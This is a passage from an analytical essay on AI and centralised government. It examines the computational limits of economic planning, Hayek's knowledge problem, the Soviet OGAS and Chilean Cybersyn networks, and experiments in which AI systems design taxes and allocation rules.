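where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, *m* is the number of constraints, and ε is how far from the best plan the planner is willing to end up. If the constraints multiply along with the quantities, the work grows as *n* to the power 3.5.

The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. In 2012 a good commercial program could handle that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat coats in the two cities as different goods. With only a thousand locations, there are 12 billion quantities to decide. The computation then takes 1,000 to the power 3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, so one second becomes roughly a thousand years.

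Several shortcuts don't help much. Accepting a rougher plan saves little, because the work grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Allowing an error of one in a thousand rather than one in a million only halves it. Computing only the prices and leaving the rest to firms is as hard as computing the whole plan. Splitting the economy into separate problems would save a lot of time if the parts were independent, but they all compete for the same workers. The planner could ignore these links, but then each processor would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would resemble the disorder of a market. Fixed costs make the problem harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a certain minimum however few people are on it, and no general-purpose algorithm handles that kind of cost efficiently.

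Cottrell and Cockshott had reached a much more optimistic figure nineteen years earlier. They imagined a table with a row and a column for each of 10 million products, showing how much of each one goes into making every other. Almost every cell is empty because each product requires only a small fraction of the others. Bread, for example, needs flour and an oven but no ball bearings. They calculated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer would take to work through the table.

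| Method | Steps grow with | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the full table directly | n³ | About 1.5 million years |
| Improve a guess in 20 passes | 20 × n² | About 3 years |
| The same, skipping empty cells (100 inputs per product) | 20 × 100 × n | About 17 minutes |

Cockshott found in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* that the effort needed to balance a plan grows only slightly faster than the number of products.

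In *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, Shalizi (2012) answered that this approach solves an easier problem. It adds up the inputs needed for a list of outputs that somebody has already chosen, using one fixed recipe for each. If the list includes gas boilers for a million homes, the computer can work out how much steel that takes, but not whether heat pumps would be better or whether a hospital needs the steel more. Shalizi thinks the adding-up is at best one step, which a planner would have to repeat many times to arrive at a plan.

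He seems to be right about the 17 minutes, but later models do choose between recipes. Dapprich and Greenwood describe one by Dapprich that picks the best combination from many feasible methods. They also report Cockshott's projection that a modern supercomputer could compute a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. The projection is so far an extrapolation from test economies with few variables. Dapprich's model plans totals for whole sectors, not deliveries to particular factories, and Dapprich and Greenwood concede that adding deliveries would make the computation much harder.

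Another pair of estimates suggests that all these figures should be treated cautiously. Lucas Engelhardt calculated in 2013 that the world's top five hundred supercomputers together would need 10.5 quintillion years to distribute 80,000 goods among six billion people. Cottrell replied that one fast machine could do it in about five minutes. Cwik and Engelhardt then corrected both calculations, added production, and concluded that modern supercomputers are still not powerful enough. The first two estimates differ by a factor of about a trillion trillion, mostly because of the choice of algorithm and how the problem is defined, so I would not rely on either in judging what an AI could do. Shalizi himself says the difficulty is one of scale rather than principle, and he expects planners to be able to handle a growing range of problems.

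All of these calculations also take the weights as settled, but somebody has to decide how many towels a nappy is worth. A firm can look at its profits, but a planner for the whole economy sets the prices that determine profits, so profits can't guide the plan. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but filling in the details would involve value judgments too. An AI could produce millions of weights, but they would still be its own or its guesses at other people's. Markets also weight people's wants, since they respond only to those that people have the money to pay for. Shalizi is scathing about this because it makes the whims of the rich matter more than the needs of the poor.

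### What the café manager knows

Hayek was more worried about the facts that go into the calculation, and AI might change more here than faster computers did. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) examine this possibility with a model of a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. The model is about *decision rights*, the power to decide whatever the contracts leave open, which belongs to whoever owns the cafés.

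Much useful work is hard to require by contract. A café manager, for example, will learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat only if she expects to gain from it. In the model, the parties first agree on who owns what, then make efforts of this kind, and then divide the proceeds. Each party's share depends on how much it adds to the various groups that could do business together. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, which strengthens her position when they divide the proceeds. If headquarters owns the café, she can't do that, so she has less reason to learn about the neighbourhood.

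Running the cafés together also has advantages, such as joint buying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use λ for the factor by which this multiplies the value of a little extra effort. They use α for the share of that value, before any such multiplication, that a manager could get on her own. Leaving out a term that is the same either way, a manager's incentive is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and to 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

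$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha$$

If she could get half the value on her own, for instance, running the cafés together would have to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5. Central ownership always strengthens headquarters' incentives, so it can sometimes be better even below this threshold.

Hayek's argument applies when a café is useless without its manager's knowledge and the manager cannot pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates, it gains nothing from owning the other café. Central ownership then takes away the managers' fallback without giving headquarters more reason to invest, so the managers should own the cafés. If the managers can pass on their knowledge, headquarters can acquire it along with the café, and the original threshold applies again.

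Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes knowledge transferable in several ways. It turns old paper records into searchable data. It learns from recordings of people at work, such as transcripts of skilled employees' conversations, and so captures know-how they never wrote down. It also finds patterns that no human could find, for example in fraud detection. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that Walmart's machine learning systems can now use detailed sales data to give the executive the advantage.

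Headquarters also needs enough capacity to use what it receives. Suppose there are *N* cafés and it can process the information from only *K* of them in time to act. If the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to come out ahead when

$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With a hundred cafés, and α still at one half, a headquarters that can handle twenty of them needs a λ of about 7.6. If AI lets it handle all hundred, it needs a λ of only about 1.5. The difference comes entirely from how much headquarters can process. Current AI systems already raise this capacity by taking in hundreds of pages at once and searching much larger stores of data for anything else they need.

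The model predicts that firms will grow larger, that fewer firms will make more of each industry's sales, and that local managers will have less freedom. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's most vivid example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which in the 1980s installed a system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make it. Walmart connected its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and its central staff came to decide what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share of sales rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Other studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite find that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

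Most of this happened before language models existed, so it is evidence about computers in general. The cookie shops support the model quite directly, because decisions moved from managers to a central system. The retail figures support it less, because a few chains could dominate an industry while still letting local managers make decisions, and chains also grow for reasons unrelated to information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

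They also expect exceptions, because rare situations leave little data to learn from, signals take time to travel, and people may insist on human judges. But they think these exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy. That forecast depends heavily on the premise of the volume they were writing for, that AI can do all the cognitive work humans do.

### The same AI in the café

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, agrees that AI could centralise power in this way but thinks it could also do the opposite. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he notes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, and that the manual already covers many local decisions. If AI can extract a café manager's knowledge, it can also extract the marketing department's. A restaurant owner who gets forecasting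 and stock control from an AI has less need for a franchise.

In the model, this would raise α, because the manager could do more alone. If α rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the threshold with two cafés would rise from 2.5 to 3.7. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge moving outwards, but expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever local decisions depend strongly on one another. Neither they nor Goldfarb gives measurements of λ or α for a real industry, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

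Unlike the cookie shop example, Goldfarb's evidence suggests that AI can decentralise decisions. He cites an experiment in which individuals using AI matched the performance of teams without it in an innovation challenge. Shopify and Amazon's marketplace give small sellers payment systems and logistics while leaving them to decide what to sell. He also finds no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter why powerful AI would stay at headquarters, and notes that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But he says his own prediction depends on several developers continuing to compete and on governments permitting open models.

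He also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism, and with good reason. The headquarters of a café chain aims for a profit and buys its flour at a market price, but a planner for a whole economy would have to find substitutes for both profit and market prices.

### Whether people would tell the truth

A café manager may also prefer not to teach the system what she knows, if her know-how makes her hard to replace. Planned economies have a similar problem on a larger scale, because a factory manager who expects next year's target to depend on this year's reported capacity has reason to understate that capacity. Shalizi points out that planners can cope with random errors, which tend to average out, but he knows of no good mathematical way to deal with lies.

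An AI could check reports against electricity use, deliveries and sales, much as Asimov's Machines check one figure against another. This works less well against a factory that deliberately runs at 80 per cent of capacity, because its records would be accurate but wouldn't show how much more it could produce. Competitive markets don't make people honest in general, but they give a rival who can produce more cheaply a reason to show it, because he can take the slow firm's customers.

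An AI that ran the factory itself would not need the manager's report, but it would still depend on what everyone else reported. Patients who know that the sickest are treated first have a reason to exaggerate their symptoms, and people who hide income from tax collectors would also hide it from an AI that designed the taxes. Dapprich and Greenwood leave open how to handle incentives. They suggest that extra consumer goods might reward good managers and inventors, and they expect motivation to become a larger part of the debate as the computing gets easier.

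### Knowledge that markets create

Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela made a stronger version of Hayek's argument in 2023, in a paper that Dapprich and Greenwood quote and dispute. This version would hold even if every sensor worked and everyone told the truth. It distinguishes information, which people could write down under any economic system, from knowledge that arises only as people buy, sell and compete. Engineers can list a hundred ways of making a bridge, but on this view people discover which one is worth using through the market, so an AI could not collect that knowledge beforehand because it would not exist yet.

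Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model does not test the claim that the market creates knowledge, because each manager in the model has her local knowledge from the start.

A central planner might not know what people want. Someone may not know what she would pay for a faster train until there is one and it has a price. Advocates of planning would let her choose. Dapprich would give people tokens that they can spend on consumer goods but can't pass on, and would adjust the token prices until goods neither ran out nor piled up. If apples then sold for more than they cost to produce, the planner would order more apples. Dapprich and Greenwood say this directly addresses the objection. I think it does, but by keeping something very like a market for consumers. The method also relies on recent purchases, so the planner would need good forecasts whenever tastes were changing quickly.

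Knowledge of costs is another candidate, but Boettke and Candela's argument looks weaker here. Given all hundred ways of making the bridge, an optimiser can find the best one for the plan. It also produces *shadow prices*, which measure how much more the plan could achieve with one more unit of steel or land. Mises's railway planner could use these to compare the tunnel with the detour without a market in steel or land. Somebody would still have to supply accurate figures for each method, which is Hayek's original problem.

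The argument is strongest when applied to invention. No planner can include in its calculations a production method that nobody has thought of. The economist Robert Murphy argued that planners would have to consider an infinite number of possible future products, but Cottrell and others replied that entrepreneurs can't do that either. A market does, however, have many people who can independently decide to back an idea, so an inventor rejected by one investor can try another. If a sole planner rejects her, she has no one else to ask. The planner could fund rival teams and promise to be patient with them, but it would still decide who got the money and for how long. An AI that invented things itself would face a similar problem, since it alone would judge which of its ideas were worth testing.

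This is an argument for many independent decision-makers more than for prices themselves. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept part of it. They say local decisions may have the advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation.

### Total planning and partial planning

Even the defenders of planning in this debate rarely want to plan everything. Lange kept markets for consumer goods and labour, and Dapprich keeps something close to a consumer market. Capitalist economies also already contain a great deal of planning. Shalizi cites the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars looking at the Earth through a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines. The visitor sees mostly green, because most people work inside organisations where somebody tells them what to do.

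Boettke and Candela's argument is compatible with much more centralisation than exists now. Walmart can decide from headquarters what every store will stock because it buys at market prices and can see when a competitor does better. An AI could run a much larger company in the same way if it still had market prices and competitors. The argument gets stronger as mergers remove outside buyers, sellers and rivals, but none of these writers says at what point the remaining prices would become useless.

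An AI could also govern a society without planning its production. It could write the laws, set the taxes and divide up the budget while shops and factories went on trading, and this would still be centralised AI government. Shalizi observes that central banks are planning bodies that set certain prices, and that his criticism of Soviet-style planning doesn't apply to such interventions. The AI would have to decide how many hospital beds to pay for without market prices to go by, but health ministries do this already. To meet the capability condition, it would have to do better than they do, which is a much lower standard than finding the best possible plan for 12 billion quantities.

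I therefore think the knowledge problem is a serious objection to an AI that replaces markets, but a fairly weak one to an AI that replaces ministers. The difference would shrink if nobody could restrain the AI, because markets would then exist only as long as the AI allowed them. An investor who expected it to seize successful firms would have little reason to start one.

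## Two national computer networks, OGAS and Cybersyn

While economists argued over whether a computer could plan an economy, scientists in the Soviet Union and Chile tried to build systems that would help to run one. The Soviet project, the All-State Automated System or OGAS, never got the money it needed. Chile built parts of a smaller system, Cybersyn, between 1971 and 1973, before a military coup ended the work. In explaining why both failed, the scholars who have studied the projects most closely put much more weight on institutions and politics than on the common explanation that the computers of the time were too weak. A modern AI might therefore not remove the main obstacle.

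### A network for the Soviet economy

OGAS came out of *cybernetics*, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, especially how they use the results of their actions to correct themselves. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an engineer and colonel, proposed linking computers at large factories and government agencies into a single management system. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), he never won the support of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader.

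Viktor Glushkov, who headed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, produced the most ambitious plan. In his network, one main centre in Moscow would connect to as many as 200 regional centres in large cities, and these would connect to as many as 20,000 local sites at factories and other important workplaces. Any site would be able to contact any other over telephone lines.

In *How Not to Network a Nation*, the media scholar Benjamin Peters (2016) writes that Glushkov aimed to manage the national economy through a computer network. The system would process reports from hundreds of thousands of workers, factory managers and administrators, and adjust the plan as conditions changed. If a steelworks fell behind, for example, planners could in principle see at once which factories were waiting for its steel and redirect supplies. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash, according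 to Danny Reviews' review of the book. He expected savings of about five times the investment over the first fifteen years.

Even a finished OGAS would not have been a centralised AI government, because the Soviet leadership would still have chosen the economy's goals. *A lost cyber utopia* quotes the historian Slava Gerovitch, who observed that the cyberneticians hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined".

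### The meeting of 1 October 1970

Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo, the committee that ran the country, in Stalin's former office in the Kremlin. New East Digital Archive reports that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, had promised to back it, but neither came to the meeting.

The Central Statistical Administration ran the project, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw it as a threat to his ministry. The Politburo refused full funding and, in Peters's words, left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved". The Communist Party Congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local information systems. Glushkov then proposed another national network, which also got too little money.

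Garbuzov had an ordinary reason to resist. A ministry that controls the figures can influence government decisions, and it loses some of that influence when a rival's computer holds them. Soviet departments were already unusually secretive with one another. *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Secret Leviathan*, a study based on Soviet archives, describes the walls between them as equal in height to those between the state and the public. One of its examples is a 1948 dispute between the Interior Ministry and the Finance Ministry, which was then preparing the national budget.

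The ministries were willing to use computers themselves. Glushkov and Kitov built a management system for the Ministry of Radio Industry, and it became the model for nine defence ministries. Such a system gives a minister a better view of his own factories, whereas OGAS would have given that view to people outside the ministry.

Any central system is likely to meet this kind of resistance, because the officials who would lose power to it also have to fund it, supply its data and carry out its instructions. A central planner needs his officials' cooperation much as Hume's tyrant needed his guards', and they can withhold it without rebelling, by sending figures late or asking for another study. A more capable AI could perhaps detect some of this once it was running, but officials would first have to approve its budget.

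The episode also bears on the unity condition, because a ruling party with no legal opposition could not get its own ministries behind one network. On paper, the Politburo was the kind of final authority that Hobbes wanted. But Peters told Stephen Hutchings in *An Interview with Benjamin Peters* that the Soviet state was a hierarchy only in principle. In practice, he considers it an informal "heterarchy", which means roughly that no fixed ranking decided who prevailed in a dispute.

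Peters contrasts OGAS with ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which went online in 1969. He argues that well-managed state subsidies and cooperation among researchers made ARPANET work, while self-interested Soviet institutions competed without restraint. As he puts it, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." The comparison is a little unfair to the Soviet side, because ARPANET connected researchers' computers and did not threaten to take over the US Treasury's work. An American plan to manage every factory from Washington would also have met opposition.

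### The shortage of Soviet computers

Some evidence supports the view that the Soviet Union lacked the computers for OGAS. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a January 1970 count of 5,500 working computers in the country, compared with 62,500 in the United States and 24,000 in Western Europe. Soviet factories made only about 350 of the BESM-6, an advanced model, over twenty years. Peters writes that OGAS was to connect tens of thousands of computer centres. If each centre had needed its own machine, the network would have required several times as many computers as the country had.

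Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, nevertheless rejects technological backwardness as the explanation for OGAS's failure, because the Soviet military had working networks. Soviet engineers could therefore connect computers over long distances when one powerful organisation wanted them to, but they might still have been unable to equip 20,000 civilian sites, let alone calculate a detailed plan for millions of products.

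The shortage would probably have delayed OGAS for years and forced Glushkov to shrink it, but the project met opposition from the finance minister first. Nobody found out whether the system could have improved Soviet planning, so OGAS provides almost no evidence about the capability condition. It provides even less about public acceptance, because ordinary citizens had no say. Some liberals outside the ministries opposed the plan as excessive central control.

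### Stafford Beer's nested units

Glushkov's team thought of its network as a nervous system for the economy. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who had worked in the steel industry, also took the nervous system as his model, but he wanted factories to handle most of their problems without headquarters, just as a body keeps its heart beating without conscious thought.

Beer got the chance to try this in Chile. Salvador Allende, a socialist, had won the presidency in 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, which it struggled to manage. According to *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, by the historian Eden Medina (2006), Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official at the state development agency, CORFO, wrote to Beer for advice in July 1971. Beer arrived in November and explained his ideas to Allende within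 days. When Beer reached the top of his diagram, the place he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Allende also insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic".

Beer called his design the *viable system model*. Its five levels are easiest to follow in a single company, such as a textile firm with several mills.

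1. Each mill runs itself within agreed limits and produces figures on matters such as materials used and workers absent.
2. A communication channel carries these figures between the mills and up to the director of operations.
3. The director of operations keeps the mills working together and deals with trouble that a mill can't handle.
4. A planning group thinks about the company's future, and also helps with serious problems that the director has failed to solve.
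5. The chief executive sets the overall direction and the output required.

The same pattern repeats on a larger scale. The textile firm, with its five levels, is one unit within the textile industry. The industry is one unit within CORFO, and CORFO is one unit within the nation. Each unit deals with its own problems and passes upwards only those it can't solve.

Beer based this partly on the cybernetician Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, according to which a controller needs as much variety in its responses as there is in the system it controls. A hundred factories can go wrong in far more ways than an office in Santiago can respond to, so the factories have to handle most problems themselves. Beer's conclusion was close to Hayek's, that local people should make local decisions, but his argument didn't rely on markets.

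Beer's model still has a top level. He accepted that one division must sometimes make sacrifices for the others, and thought that only the top level could settle such conflicts, much as Hobbes thought that a sovereign must settle disputes between subjects.

### What Chile built

Chile's national computer agency could spare the project only one mainframe, so the team could not put a computer in every factory. Instead, they used telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines or radio links. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from her later book, that the state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed.

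Engineers visited each factory, drew a chart of how it worked and picked about five figures to watch. They also measured "social unease" by the share of workers who were absent. The factories sent their figures by telex once a day, and a program called Cyberstride compared them with a normal range. For instance, if a cement works usually made between 900 and 1,100 tonnes a day, a report of 1,020 would need no attention.

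Cyberstride also used Bayesian statistics, a method of revising probabilities as new data arrive, to judge what an unusual figure meant. A fall to 850 tonnes might be a single bad day, a sudden drop to a new level or the start of a steady decline. If it looked serious, the program would warn only the firm's manager, who would have a fixed time to fix the problem. The warning would go to the committee for his industry, and then further up, only if he failed. The team set this grace period separately for each firm, which Beer called "designing freedom" because a longer period gave the firm more independence.

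| Part | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Carry daily figures and messages between firms and Santiago | Worked, and the government used it regularly |
| Cyberstride, the statistical program | Spot unusual figures and warn of trouble | Produced its first printout in March 1972, but staff did not follow the planned order of warnings |
| CHECO, the economic simulator | Let officials try out policies before adopting them | Never got beyond experiments |
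| The operations room | Let officials view the data together and decide what to do | A prototype existed by late December 1972, but never went into operation |

The simulator failed its early tests against national statistics, and Beer's team blamed the delay in producing those statistics. The operations room became the most famous part of the project, although it was never used to run anything. It had seven chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens, with large buttons that a man could thump to make a point. Beer left out keyboards because he assumed the men in the chairs would not be able to type.

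Medina reports that by May 1973 Cybersyn included, to some degree, 26.7 per cent of the nationalised firms, and that these firms earned half the sector's revenue.

### The truck strike

In October 1972 some 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against the government's nationalisation policy. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them in trying to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre in Santiago and extended the telex network beyond the factories. From about 2,000 messages a day, the government learned where fuel and raw materials were running short, which roads were open and where its trucks were. Gustavo Silva, an energy official at CORFO, credited the network with coordinating the 200 trucks whose drivers were still loyal to the government.

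Allende's government survived the strike, though it had to bring three senior military officers into the cabinet. The network probably helped a good deal, but much of the evidence comes from officials who had worked with it, and Medina allows for doubt about how much it contributed. People used the telex machines to report where the trucks were, and officials decided where to send them, so the success had little to do with automated decisions.

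The network remained useful afterwards. CORFO combined reports from all over the country into a daily summary for the president, with charts based on figures a few days old. Until then the government had waited about six months for economic statistics.

In August 1973 there was a second truck strike. The network again showed which roads were open and which trucks were available, but it could not stop people from attacking them, and by mid-August 20 people had died. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the military overthrew his government, and he died that afternoon. The new rulers tried several times to understand Cybersyn, gave up, and dismantled the room.

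### Whether a better computer would have saved Cybersyn

Computers were in short supply, and delays on the first mainframe exceeded 48 hours. This defeated the purpose of daily reports, so the team had to move to a less busy machine. But Cybersyn needed far less computing than a Soviet-style plan because it checked a handful of figures from each factory and never tried to calculate the best output for the whole economy.

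Data quality was a harder problem. The team had to keep reminding managers to send their figures, and sometimes persuaded them by promising a free telex machine. At MADEMSA, which made electric appliances, the figures motivated workers because their bonuses depended on them, but the factory dropped the project as soon as the manager who supported it left. Tomás Kohn, who modelled the textile factories, told Beer in April 1973 that he had not seen a single manager really motivated by the central idea.

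Cybersyn's figures also covered only production, while many of Chile's problems lay elsewhere. Inflation was out of control, traders were hoarding goods, copper prices were falling, and the United States had cut off much of the country's credit. A faster computer would have reported these problems sooner but not fixed them. Flores, by then economics minister, concluded that the system could not solve problems of this size.

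Cybersyn's one clear achievement in capability was to gather some kinds of information much faster than before. Its attempt to predict how the economy would behave failed, and it had little power to get decisions carried out. The nationalised sector was not very unified either. The governing coalition divided managers' jobs equally among its parties, regardless of the talent each had available, and some workers refused to obey a manager from a party other than their own.

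Nobody properly tested public acceptance. The truck drivers were fighting nationalisation rather than Cybersyn, and most factory workers did not know that the system existed. Critics who knew about it found it sinister. One Chilean magazine called it Mr Beer's "big brother", and another claimed in a headline that the government was controlling people by computer. Beer had also planned meters for people's homes, so that they could signal pleasure or displeasure at politicians' speeches on television. He hoped this would make the government more responsive, but critics might well have seen the meters as another means of control.

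### A weak test of central rule

Beer designed Cybersyn to keep decisions away from the centre wherever possible, so neither its failure nor any successes would be more than weak evidence about centralised AI government. If anything, it is a better example for supporters of distributed systems, although Chile never fully implemented the design.

Cybersyn was more centralised in practice than in design. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, recalled that his office ran the factories' figures through the mainframe each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without first warning the individual managers. The grace period that was supposed to protect a factory's independence therefore gave little protection. Bypassing it had not required any change to the law or the network.

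Worker participation was no more successful. Beer wanted workers to help build the models of their own factories because he thought nobody knew a plant better. The engineers were told to work with the workers, but often talked down to them or dealt only with management. Kohn thought managers accepted the project only as far as it gave them better tools for traditional management.

In April 1973 Beer warned that if people took the system apart and used only the pieces they liked, those pieces "could become instruments of oppression". Opposition politicians had already written to congratulate him on the design, leaving out the workers. The repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

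## Experiments in which an AI sets the rules or runs a business

OGAS never ran, and Cybersyn left decisions to people, so neither showed how well a machine would decide. Researchers have recently tested this directly, though on a much smaller scale. Some had an AI set taxes or share out money in a game, and others put one in charge of a real shop. The games mostly test whether an AI can find a good rule and predict how people will respond to it. The shops also test whether it can find out what is going on around it and get things done.

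### Taxes for simulated workers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated economy in which four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers are computer programs, and the more skilled ones earn more for the same house. Without being told to specialise, the skilled workers learn to buy materials and build, while the rest learn to gather and sell. Another program, the planner, sets income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the workers share the revenue equally.

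The planner and the workers both use *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours the ones that raise its score. A worker's score rises with income after tax and falls with effort. Because everyone learns at once, a change in taxes alters which work pays, the workers' response alters which taxes are best, and the learning can easily cycle without settling. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers first. They introduced the penalty for effort gradually, then taxes at random rates, and only later let the planner start looking for good rates. From then on, the planner and the workers kept adjusting to each other.

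The planner's score is productivity multiplied by equality. Productivity is the workers' total income before tax, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. Suppose a higher tax cuts total income from 1,000 coins to 900 but raises equality from 0.5 to 0.6. The score rises from 500 to 540, so the planner would keep the higher tax.

The main comparison was with a standard formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the tax rate on the next coin earned at income *z*:

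$$T'(z) = \frac{1-G(z)}{1-G(z)+a(z)\,e}$$

Here *G* is the weight society gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*, where 1 is the average weight, *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as incomes rise, and *e* is the *elasticity*, or how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 2, the formula gives a tax rate of 26 per cent when *e* is 0.87 but only 9 per cent when *e* is 3. In the experiment, the usual statistical estimate of *e*, based on the workers' incomes and taxes, was about 0.87, but the formula produced its best results with a value of around 3.

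The mismatch arose largely because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax led the best builder to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the poorest workers lost income even though their tax rate hadn't changed.

Zheng and colleagues used the value of *e* that worked best for the formula, but the planner still beat it by over 12 per cent with four workers and by 8.6 per cent with ten. It did so even though high earners had learned to reduce their tax by bunching their income into some years. In a simpler economy, where each worker makes only one decision and the formula's assumptions hold, the planner's results matched the formula's, which suggests that the method works.

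The size of the gain depends on how outcomes are scored. When the planner aimed instead at the workers' wellbeing, with extra weight for low earners, its lead over the formula fell to about 2 per cent in the simulation with ten workers. Among the human-designed taxes, the Saez tax always beat a simplified version of the American federal income tax on wellbeing, but often lost to it on equality times productivity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the planner's lead also depends on the model including all the ways people can respond. A simulated builder can shift income between years, but he can't emigrate or hide his earnings.

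A minister would also have trouble defending the results to taxpayers. With four workers, the planner set its highest rates on middle incomes and lower ones on the brackets either side. Zheng and colleagues concede that they can't explain its schedules intuitively, and the schedules varied between scenarios. In *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review co-written by some of the field's pioneers, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues describe rates of over 50 per cent at every income and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes, which they doubt would be politically acceptable. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), the AI Economist team declined to endorse using its simulated policies for real policymaking.

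### A rule that players voted for

The workers in the AI Economist were programs, and its designers chose the score it was trained to maximise. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead tested a planner on people and used their votes to decide what counted as a good rule.

Four people play an investment game online for real money. In each of ten rounds, they receive coins and each decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60 per cent. A referee divides the fund among the players. One player, the *head* player, gets ten coins a round, while the other three get equal amounts, between two and ten coins each depending on the group. If the referee splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so each player earns most by contributing nothing and taking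 a share of what the others put in.

The researchers compared the AI's rule with three that correspond to familiar political positions. To see how the rules differ, suppose the head player puts in five of his ten coins and the others each put in all four of theirs. The fund then grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| How the rule divides the fund | Head player gets | Each other player gets | Vote for the AI's rule against it |
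|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66% |
| In proportion to the coins each player put in | 8.0 | 6.4 | 61% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins each player put in | 3.9 | 7.8 | 55% |

Each of these rules has a weakness. When players receive equal shares, contributions fall over time. Paying players according to the number of coins they put in preserves the head player's advantage. Paying them according to the fraction of their coins they put in gives the head player little reason to contribute, which leaves less for everyone.

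To train the AI, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing the game and built neural networks that imitated how they played and voted. The AI then tried out rules on these imitation players to find the one that would win the most votes. The researchers tested that rule on new people, added their choices to the data, and repeated the process. The final rule resembled the third one in the table, but it paid almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half of their coins.

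People who had played under both rules then voted on which to use in a final round. The AI's rule won overall against each of the three other rules. In the most unequal groups, where the head player had ten coins and the others had two each, it got 47 per cent of the vote against the third rule, a statistical tie.

Another test suggests why the human data mattered. The researchers trained a second AI on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this AI paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, who held three of the four votes. But in human groups the richest player soon stopped contributing, everyone did worse, and 57 per cent of voters preferred the AI trained on human behaviour.

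Koster and colleagues also recruited 61 former players as human referees, trained them for about an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players preferred the AI to the human referees by 63 per cent to 37. The human referees tended to give too little to poorer players who contributed generously. Koster and colleagues nevertheless reject "AI government" as a conclusion from their work and want elected people to keep control of implementing policies. They also acknowledge that a system trained to win majority votes could neglect minorities.

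Later experiments with people support the finding that an AI can improve cooperation in a game. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, had an AI recommend which players should be connected to each other. These groups finished with a cooperation rate of 77.7 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed.

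In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used a harder game, in which a manager hands out money from a shared pool and players decide how much to return. The money they return grows by 40 per cent, but the pool empties if they keep too much. An AI manager earned its players roughly 150 per cent more than the best of three simple rules did. It cut off people who returned nothing, typically for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

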